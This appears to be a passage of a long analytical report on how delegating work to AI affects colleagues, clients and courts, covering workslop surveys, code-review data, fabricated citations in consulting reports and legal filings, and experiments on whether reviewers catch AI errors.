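The most detailed account comes from Tim Metz, a content marketer at the agency Animalz, whom Lila Shroff profiled in The Atlantic's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* in December 2025. Metz, then 44, told her that he used AI for up to eight hours a day, sometimes with six sessions running at once, and feared the "Google Maps-ification" of his mind. When he worried that a tree might fall on his house, he sent Claude photographs and, on its advice, took his family to sleep at a friend's, but the tree did not fall. Before the interview, he had Claude predict Shroff's questions,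 and it got three right. Shroff calls compulsive users like him "LLeMmings", according to Briefly's *Are you outsourcing your intelligence to AI?*.

In *Confessions of an AI Addict*, Metz (2025) admits that Claude wrote 90% of some guest posts he was ghostwriting. The credited author did not know this and approved the posts with compliments. Metz later accepted AI-generated outlines without adding ideas of his own, and prepared for podcast interviews he hosted by doing little more than reading AI-written questions. He also did not read the research behind his articles, which can let invented sources into print.

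His main advice is to do the hard thinking before involving AI, because otherwise its ideas will anchor yours. He wrote the essay by hand to find out whether he could still write without AI. He got used to this in less than an hour and wrote 500 to 600 words in each half-hour session. He could still write, but he can't tell whether he had become worse at it because he had no earlier test to compare with.

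In *Confessions of an AI Addict, 2026 Edition*, Metz (2026) says he found the advice hard to follow and, for most of the following year, failed to write by hand every day. He was running six or seven sessions of Claude Code at a time, and the agent produced more plans and drafts than he could read. Better models made fewer obvious mistakes, but he found the remaining ones harder to spot. For months, a useless script delayed every reply by about ten seconds, which he estimates added up to 27 hours of waiting. He was no longer sure he added value, though he said that on good days AI helped him make things he could never have made alone.

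Metz's case shows that an experienced writer can delegate almost all of a job and satisfy the person he is writing for. It doesn't show that the posts attracted readers, or that he would have written better ones himself. Nor does it show how common such delegation is, because Shroff was writing about heavy users and Metz had already published a confession. Metz's essays appear on his employer's website beside an invitation to subscribe, and a story of addiction makes better marketing than one of moderate use.

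His fear of dependence deserves some weight, since he admits to things that could embarrass him at work. But dependence can mean a habit that is hard to break or a lost skill, and his account is better evidence of a habit. The same is true of the account of James Bedford, an educator who also appears in *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*. Bedford gave up AI for a month, enjoyed the clarity of thinking for himself, and then went straight back to using it.

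The habit can also start with a careful plan. In the newsletter Solo Success School, a content writer describes setting up customised chatbots in December 2024 to draft clients' articles. The writer planned to do the first 10% of the work by writing the prompts, leave the next 80% to AI, and do the last 10% by polishing the draft before publication. Within a few months, they had stopped evaluating and editing the drafts.

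## What unreviewed AI work costs colleagues

When a writer stops editing a chatbot's drafts, someone else may have to edit them. The blogger Hidde calls this "second-hand burdening" and gives a composite example drawn from several real situations. Bob uses AI to write a web page about an air fryer in just under two minutes. His manager, Alice, then spends almost a full day documenting the page's mistakes, which include the wrong voltage and two features the fryer doesn't have.

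Suppose Bob would have needed eight hours to write the page himself, and Alice one hour to review it. With AI, the job takes about eight hours, almost all of them Alice's, before she corrects anything. Bob gains a free day, but the company saves only about an hour, which is probably worth less than the difference between their salaries.

Alice's review is slow partly because Bob didn't write the page, so he can't tell her what it means or where the voltage came from. She also has to read everything closely. The economists Fahn and Li point out that length and polish used to be imperfect but informative signs of effort, so people could often spot weak work quickly. Polish is no longer a useful sign.

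### The workslop survey

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp popularised the term "workslop" in the Harvard Business Review. It means AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

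Unreviewed AI work also damaged the sender's reputation. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 54% of recipients considered the sender less creative, 50% less capable and 42% less trustworthy. About a third didn't want to work with that person again.

Most workslop passed between colleagues of similar rank, but some went up or down the hierarchy. MacLellan (2025) quotes a project manager who received poor work from her supervisor, in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*. She felt too uncomfortable to ask for a new version, so the supervisor may never have learned that anything was wrong. She did the work herself and fell behind on other projects.

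### What the $9 million means

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The monthly figure excludes unaffected employees, according to *The hidden cost of workslop*. Applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22.3 million a year. If 40% are affected, the annual cost is 4,000 × $186 × 12, or about $8.9 million. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share as 41%, which raises the cost to about $9.2 million.

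The total is therefore consistent, but the average cost across all employees is about $74 a month. The $186 figure is easy to misread because BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* lists it as a cost "per employee" and leaves out the step that reduces the total.

BetterUp calls the $9 million a minimum because it excludes damaged relationships and staff turnover. But the figure is probably much too high as an estimate of what AI adds to the cost of bad work. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that people spend about 20 minutes more on each instance of bad work when the sender has used AI. The remaining hour and a half or so is time they would have spent dealing with poor work done without AI.

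If AI made bad documents slower to deal with but no more common, the extra cost would be 20/116 of $9 million, or roughly $1.5 million a year. AI probably increases their number too, because it makes long, empty reports easy to produce, but the survey can't show by how much.

### Can people recognise workslop?

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, reproduces the survey's main question, which covered work that respondents *believed* was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, was low in quality "and/or" seemed to lack effort. A useful memo could therefore count as workslop if the reader thought the sender had made too little effort.

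Collins objects that people produced bad work long before language models, and that those who send workslop might have sent something just as bad without AI. Liebscher's 20-minute figure is a partial answer, although it seems to depend on guesses about work that people never received. Collins also points out that the survey asked about bad AI work but not about AI work that saved the recipient time. Respondents may also have answered carelessly, since about 10% said they saw the sender as more creative, capable and trustworthy after receiving workslop.

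People may also judge work as poor because they think AI wrote it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report, without judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. Some of the lost respect in the workslop survey may therefore be a reaction to AI rather than to bad work.

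This gives senders a reason to hide their use of AI. One person interviewed for *The Fabricated Front* (2026) removes filler from AI-written reports, replaces words they would not normally use and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake so that colleagues will think a person wrote the reports. Readers are more likely to recognise AI work when the sender has not disguised it in this way, so the AI work they notice is probably worse than average.

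Senders at least know whether they used AI, so their admissions, including those in GoTo's survey, deserve some weight as evidence that the problem is real. The preprint *Workslop* reports a survey of 962 US desk workers in which 52.7% admitted sending workslop. Axios gives a much lower figure, 18% of those who use AI at work, so the result probably depends heavily on how researchers define an admission.

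### Later surveys

In the preprint, 38% of workers had received workslop and spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The same group of researchers wrote the preprint, and it may include many of the same respondents, so it is not an independent replication.

In April 2026, the business website Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 employed US adults and found that 45% had fixed or redone a coworker's work because they believed it relied too much on AI. Only 7% did so regularly, while 16% had done so once or twice, according to Q92.3, a radio station that published the results. According to Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, 77% also review colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than fully human work, which takes time even when the work is good.

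In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees to describe good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Though they were not asked about this directly, 187 of about 990 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One objected to colleagues who answered a question by sending back AI's response, because the person asking had probably already tried AI. Others disliked getting unchecked documents with a note asking them to verify the contents.

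The 18.9% is the share who mentioned the problem, which may differ from the share who had experienced it. The question also invited complaints, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the answers are consistent with the complaints Microsoft's product managers made about unrevised work.

### What company records show

Programming leaves better records than most office work. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

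The company roughly reached the target after ten months. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

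| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Colleagues who receive more work than they can check may check less of it, and surveys of time spent repairing bad work would miss this.

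Quality did not clearly fall. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. This is some evidence that the company had been doing more human review than it needed, or that automated review is a reasonable substitute. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether code is becoming harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains are probably higher than most firms could expect.

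Reviewing can take senior people away from their own work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that after the launch of an early version of GitHub Copilot, core contributors to open-source projects wrote less code relative to other contributors and reviewed slightly more. The paper reports a relative fall of 42.9% in code submissions, but its coefficient of −0.357 implies a fall of about 30%, since e^−0.357 is about 0.70.

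Reviewers can use AI too, but this may not ease their workload. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational said that AI helped them review faster and better. Even so, those who used it for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. They may have adopted it because they were already overloaded.

Records from other office jobs are harder to interpret. ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' computer use, compared 10,584 people over the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose 104% and time on chat rose 145%, and no type of work took less time. Workslop could have contributed, but so could a new job or a busier season. It is doubtful that AI was the main cause, because the increases were so large in every category.

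### Why people send it

Employees who send unreviewed AI work save time for themselves but leave the checking to someone else, so a busy employee can benefit even when the company loses more than it gains. Many people also don't check the AI answers they use for their own purposes. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

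Employers can make this worse. In the preprint, people were more likely to send workslop if their organisation encouraged AI use, if they had little control over how they used it, if they did not feel safe admitting problems at work, or if they trusted AI highly. *The hidden cost of workslop* adds that 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. One of the Microsoft respondents said that everyone, themselves included, put their work into AI because the company told them to.

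HRMorning's *The Rise of Workslop* quotes a later article in which the researchers who popularised the term blame workslop on "unclear AI mandates and overwhelmed teams". This is plausible, but the survey evidence is correlational, and companies that push AI hardest may also have more AI work of every kind, good and bad. BetterUp also has an interest in this explanation. It says that trust within teams and a confident attitude to AI protect against workslop, and that neither comes from a better AI tool. It sells coaching meant to develop such attitudes.

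Some executives who promoted AI have noticed the problem. In 2025, Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee. By September 2026, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, was warning about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers (Southern, 2026, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*). Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-generated messages between staff. Such a ban may encourage people to disguise the messages they generate with AI.

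### Does AI still save time overall?

The available figures suggest that AI probably saves more time than workslop wastes. If 38% of workers lose 3.4 hours a month to workslop, the average loss across all workers is about 1.3 hours, or just under 1% of a full-time month. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, estimate from a representative survey of Korean workers that AI reduces working time by 3.8%. Even if that applied only to the 51.8% who use AI for work, the average saving across all workers would be about 2%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and depend on what people remember.

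A survey by the software company Workday also suggests that AI saves time overall. According to HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds*, employees spend nearly four of every ten hours saved by AI on correcting or rewriting its output, which leaves about six.

Workers who save time don't necessarily produce more. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time workers saved and changes in their output, because workers mostly took the time as leisure during working hours. This benefits the workers, but if the sender rests for an hour and the recipient puts off a client's project to fix the sender's work, the company can lose output even while total working time falls.

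Most experiments can't show how unreviewed AI work affects colleagues because they study only the person using the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that randomised trials measure how long a worker takes, how highly independent evaluators rate the result, or both. Neither measure includes colleagues' time. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, for example, the quality scores weren't adjusted for the time it takes to read longer proposals.

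In a better trial, researchers would randomly give AI to some teams and not others, then record how long everyone spent writing, reading, checking and redoing work. The teams without AI would show how much bad work people produce anyway. Researchers would also have to count the time that good AI work saves recipients, and follow the results long enough to find mistakes that nobody noticed at first.

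How many people read each document could matter as much as how many documents are bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI saves an employee 60 minutes on each memo, but one memo in six is so poor that a colleague spends two hours repairing it. The repairs average 20 minutes per memo, so the company still saves 40 minutes. But if five people read each memo, and each spends ten extra minutes on it because they no longer trust a polished document, that adds 50 minutes, and the company loses 10 minutes per memo overall.

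## Reports and court filings with invented sources

Colleagues who receive careless AI-made work can send it back or quietly fix it. Clients and judges have less reason to expect such work, because a firm or lawyer has vouched for what they receive. The best-documented failures of this kind involve fabricated citations, meaning references, quotations or court cases that a language model invented and a person passed on as real.

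Citations are easy to invent because their form is regular. A model trained on thousands of footnotes about welfare law can combine a real professor's name, a likely title, a real publisher and believable page numbers into a citation for a book that doesn't exist. A model that searches the web has less need to guess, but it can still cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support.

### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

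In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm, to independently review whether the computer system that automates welfare penalties was working as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000), according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives.

Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a reference in the report to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He immediately concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge then alerted journalists.

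Letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show what happened next.

- 22 August 2025: The department forwarded a journalist's list of doubtful references to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of the day. Crawford had confirmed that two works attributed to her did not exist. The report cited one of them on five different pages. An article by Carolyn Adams seemed not to exist either, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title.
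- 2 September: Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance. It said that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It also said it had told the employment department the cause.
- 8 September: Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this. Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations, she wrote, but had never attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct its statement and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.
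- 26 September: Deloitte delivered a corrected report. It also sent copies with the changes marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution".

The department published the corrected report in early October and confirmed the refund, which was about 22% of the original contract price. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted the full amount back.

The department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could use AI for one purpose, analysing the system's code with a model that the department licensed and hosted. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte says that the corrected report records this use, but does not mention disclosing the two uses it had blamed for the errors, the AI-written case summary and the AI-completed citations. Paoli correctly reports that the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. But that disclosure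 appears to cover the code analysis, so a reader could easily misunderstand what caused the errors.

By Deloitte's account, its staff had delegated only chores, but some of the tasks involved more than formatting. Completing a footnote requires finding the source to fill in what is missing, and a model that can't find it may produce something plausible instead. Summarising a court case requires deciding what mattered in it, even if the purpose is only to fit a format.

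### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte says its corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. The department also said the substance of the review stood. Both claims are plausible for the technical part of the work, since a conclusion drawn from the system's code does not depend on a law professor's book.

It is less convincing for the legal and policy arguments. According to the complaint the journalist passed on, Deloitte cited Carney's article to justify a principle of software design, whereas Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the wrong title would therefore not make the footnote support the sentence. Court decisions are part of the evidence on a system that penalises people, but the original report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of a court case.

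If Deloitte could remove every false source without changing a recommendation, no recommendation depended on those sources. The recommendations may have been based on other evidence or on the consultants' own experience. Clients pay for experienced opinion, but they should be able to tell it apart from published research, and the false footnotes made that harder.

Deloitte and the department both vouched for the report's findings, and both had a stake in them. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed what the firm calls an "independent review", and the department had commissioned and published the report. Their letters do not mention anyone else testing the conclusions. The findings may well be sound, but Deloitte's assurance is weak evidence for them.

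The argument also affects the size of a refund. To get all its money back, a client has to show that the work was worth little or nothing. The firm has a better case for returning only part of the fee if it can show that the errors were limited to the footnotes.

### The Newfoundland health report

Deloitte's Canadian firm gave much the same reply in a case where it is harder to accept. In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on health care, including virtual care and staff retention. The report cost nearly $1.6 million. That November, the Independent, a local news outlet, found that it cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with papers they had not written.

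Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that the Deloitte Canada report cited a non-existent paper under the names of Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, and six other people, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report and had only been "selectively" used to support a small number of citations. It promised corrections, which it said would not affect the findings.

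But the Independent found that the report had used invented papers to draw conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analysis recommends a $10,000 bonus because it keeps a nurse in the province for an extra year, and the only source for the extra year is an invented paper. Deleting the footnote would leave the calculation with no basis until someone found a real study with a similar result. By late November 2025, nobody had announced a refund.

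### Reports that firms publish to win business

Both Deloitte reports were paid advice to governments. Consulting firms also publish free reports to show their expertise and attract clients, and false claims in these can mislead people who are deciding what to buy.

In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* rates five as accurate and 12 as too vague to trace. The other 28 were garbled versions of real sources, often with a paraphrased title or the wrong author.

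The claims attached to these references were a more serious problem. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents, but the release does not mention AI. It also cited a web page about "agents" at the telecoms company KPN, but those agents were people. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Transport for London and Swiss Federal Railways complained to the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report, according to Constantin (2026), *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

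In July 2026, a later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports by PwC's Middle East firm. PwC had designed them to bring in consulting work, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). One report promotes a method called "Citizen Pulse", which it says the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use. None of the pages it cites mentions the method. PwC's Australian firm ran surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023, so part of the claim may be a distorted account of those surveys. Another report says that China has 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but its source gives 3.58 million.

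The Decoder reports that PwC told the Financial Times it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". That does not answer the main criticism. If the four governments don't use Citizen Pulse, no citation could support the claim that they do, and PwC needs to withdraw it.

The accusation against Accenture is less settled. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the firm. Fifteen of them come from a paper on AI in African farming that Accenture wrote with a Spanish university, although Tech Times UK's headline, *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), places all 31 in one report. Accenture says the other two papers are not its official publications. It attributes the mistakes in the farming paper to human error and says there is no evidence that AI caused them.

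A Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting, 中新经纬's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), adds that the errors included wrong titles and authors' names, and that Accenture will correct the paper. A co-founder of GPTZero says most of the errors fit the pattern of AI mistakes, though people make such mistakes too. Accenture considers employees' use of AI in promotion decisions, which gives them a reason to use it but doesn't show that they used it here. The dispute matters beyond this paper because Accenture was named in September 2026 as an independent assessor of the safety of Anthropic's models.

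### How strong is GPTZero's evidence?

GPTZero profits from alarm about false citations and ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its product, but this is not a good reason to reject findings that anyone can check. For example, a reader can open the JR East press release and see whether it mentions AI. The Financial Times verified the errors in the KPMG report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. The newspaper also reported the errors in the PwC reports, according to Umesh's (2026) *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*.

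GPTZero's explanations of how the errors arose are less certain. Its detector puts the chance that AI wrote the whole Citizen Pulse report at 84%, but Fortune (2026) notes that critics have often faulted such detectors for flagging human writing. One link in another PwC report carried a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that someone found the page through ChatGPT, a reasonable way to look for sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes both the tool and the extent of AI use in the KPMG case as unconfirmed.

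Counts of flagged citations also include some genuine ones, because GPTZero's tool flags anything it can't verify online. GPTZero says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. Suppose a report has 100 references, two of them invented, and the tool catches both but wrongly flags one in ten of the genuine ones. It would flag about twelve references, about ten of them genuine, and a person would have to check each one. Across the four PwC reports, only four citations met GPTZero's own definition of an AI-made fake.

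Deloitte Australia is the clearest case, because the firm itself told the government that AI had probably contributed to the errors.

### Why these errors come to light

A person can check whether a book exists in a few minutes, without knowing anything about welfare policy. People named in a false reference can also recognise it at once, as Tomblin Murphy did. But an outsider who wants to check the reasoning in a consulting report might have to repeat the analysis with data that only the firm and its client have.

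Fabricated citations are a poor guide to how much thinking people have delegated. A consultant who works through a problem carefully and then has a model tidy the footnotes is more likely to be reported in the newspapers for invented sources than one who lets a model do all the thinking and then confirms that every source exists. In BCG's experiment, the consultants who chose the wrong brand submitted memos that would have passed any check for invented sources.

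GPTZero also judged whether the sources in KPMG's report supported the claims attached to them. Its verdicts on the 33 sources it could trace are below.

| KPMG's citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 garbled ones did. The numbers are small, and GPTZero judged some sources harshly. It marked one as unsupportive because the footnote seemed to come two paragraphs too late. But a firm that only checked whether its references were accurate would have missed several false claims and spent time correcting footnotes to true ones.

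Research papers can also contain false citations without appearing to rely heavily on AI. GPTZero found invented references in papers that had passed peer review for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune that around half of these papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI. The other half did not appear to be, although GPTZero's detector may have missed some.

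The firms publish a great many reports, and GPTZero selected these because its automated search had found suspicious references in them. These cases therefore don't show how often consultants' reasoning is wrong, with or without AI.

### Why lawyers answer for what they sign

Courts have dealt with fabricated citations for longer than consulting firms have, and have clearer rules about who is responsible. The first prominent case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The court issued its decision on the fabricated cases on 22 June 2023 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

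Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers continued to stand by them. The judge counted this heavily against the lawyers and ordered the two men and their firm to pay a total of $5,000. The client also lost his case, but only because he had sued too late.

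LoDuca had not used ChatGPT, but he had signed the filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In practice, the inquiry means finding each case in a law database, reading it, and confirming that it says what the filing claims and that no later decision has overturned it. A lawyer may delegate the research to a junior colleague or use a model for it, but remains responsible for the result.

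In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges could use Rule 11 to penalise only the individual who signed a filing, not their firm. A 1993 amendment made firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances. The signer therefore has a personal reason to check the filing, and the firm has a reason to make sure signers have time to do so.

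Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions in which someone relied on AI-invented material, the largest set of figures in this area. It held 160 cases in July 2025, according to a French news article listed by Charlotin, and 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a vendor's guide to the database, gives 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

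The total tripled in less than ten months, but the share of filings with invented material may not have. Many more people now use language models, judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and Charlotin invites readers to submit cases that the database has missed. The database includes people who represent themselves, while an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) excludes them in order to study lawyers. Nobody can calculate how often AI users submit false citations without knowing how many filings involved AI.

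Like GPTZero, Charlotin offers a tool for checking references. But a court has considered the material in each case in Charlotin's database, so these cases are better evidence than a company's accusation. In some of them, the use of AI is still only inferred. For R (Munir), a British immigration case from November 2025, the database lists the AI tool only as "implied". It records one fabricated case and four real ones that the lawyer had misrepresented. A search for the names would have exposed the fabricated case, but someone had to read the other four to find the misrepresentations. The tribunal referred the lawyer for professional discipline, and the entry shows no fine.

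Specialist tools have not removed the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research products that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Current products may do better, but the library also gives United States v. Farris, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example of the problem.

### Who paid

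In Australia, Deloitte repaid about a fifth of its fee and taxpayers covered the rest, in return for a corrected report. The department blacked out the names of Deloitte's staff in the letters it released, so the public can't tell who approved the footnotes or whether that person faced any consequences. In Newfoundland, the client had paid the whole cost by the time the errors became public. Both cases presumably hurt Deloitte's reputation, but it is hard to say how much.

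KPMG and PwC had no fees to return for their marketing reports, but organisations such as UBS and the NHS had to correct false statements about themselves. Readers may also have acted on the claims before KPMG withdrew its report. GPTZero found that trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report and that chatbots were repeating its contents, which KPMG cannot undo by taking the report off its website.

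The person who signed the court filing is usually the first to face consequences, such as a fine, a disciplinary referral or public embarrassment. The firm may share the penalty. Judges and opponents lose time looking for cases that don't exist, and some judges have complained that this distracts from the merits of a dispute, Bloomberg Government reports. Clients can suffer if their lawyer loses credibility partway through a case.

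Lawyers have stronger personal reasons to check their sources than consultants do. A supervising lawyer who signs a junior's work can be penalised personally, whereas a consulting report usually goes out under the firm's name. Several product managers at Microsoft took more care over work that carried their own names. Opposing lawyers also have good reason to look up the citations in a filing, while a client who has paid for a report may prefer to believe it.

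The number of court cases involving invented sources has kept growing despite the penalties. Lawyers may underestimate the chance of getting caught, or they may trust the model. The penalties might still have prevented many more cases, but the database can't show this because it doesn't record what careful lawyers did.

### What has changed in the rules

Courts have started to make the duty to verify sources explicit. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 amendment to one southern US state's court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to check their cases, so the amendment adds little to their duties. Its main benefit is probably that having to make the statement reminds lawyers to check when they file, and makes it hard to plead ignorance afterwards.

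A rule of this kind applies to all citations, however the lawyer produced them. The Deloitte case shows two weaknesses in a different kind of rule, one that requires people to disclose their use of AI. Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed its existing internal policy on telling clients about AI use. The disclosure it later said it had added to the report was about code analysis, which nobody had blamed for the errors. To be useful, a disclosure would have to cover small tasks such as completing footnotes, which people are least likely to think worth mentioning.

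Consultants have no general equivalent of Rule 11, so their clients depend more on the contract. The Australian department could ask for its money back without a special clause on AI. Rishniw based the demand on the quality of the work, because the final payment was for a report that met professional standards, and on Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy. Other clients could similarly hold back part of the fee until someone has looked up a sample of the sources and compared them with the claims. They could also ask the firm to name the person who checked the rest.

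In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council warned that the Big Four were not tracking how AI and other automated tools affected the quality of their audits, Paoli reports. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new employee had prepared it. This is a sensible minimum, but the comparison is limited because a reviewer can ask an intern where she found a source, and she would know if she had made it up.

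## Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Reviewing AI output as if an intern had written it helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Office records can't show how often reviewers do, because they don't include mistakes that everyone missed. Researchers can measure this by giving people an AI whose mistakes the researchers already know.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment of this kind from before ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua, who later helped run the BCG trial, hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by how good the applicants were likely to be at maths. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus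 of up to $20 for accuracy.

One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had a prediction program (not a language model) that recommended whether to interview each applicant. Depending on the group, it was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters who had the program were told its accuracy in their instructions and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

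| Program's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The evidence is weak for the study's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the worse program. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The worse program had a clearer lead on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even that result was borderline.

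The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger, although "falling asleep" doesn't describe it very well. Recruiters with the 85% program spent about as long on each application as those with no program. The 75% program seems to have made people more careful than they would have been without it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions for the two groups differed in more than the percentage. One group read that their program had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words and ignored the numbers. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

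Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, so people check only when they are unsure. Suppose a recruiter checks an application whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the program is wrong about it. A better program leaves her at least 90% sure about more of the applications, so she checks fewer and misses any mistakes in the ones she skips. In the mathematical version of this argument, a useless program leads to perfect decisions because she checks everything. A perfect program also leads to perfect decisions, and mistakes happen only with programs between these extremes. This result assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification, and it is a large one for recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

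### Puzzles with planted errors

A language model's mistakes may be more convincing than a prediction program's because the model gives reasons as well as a recommendation. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on how people respond to such mistakes.

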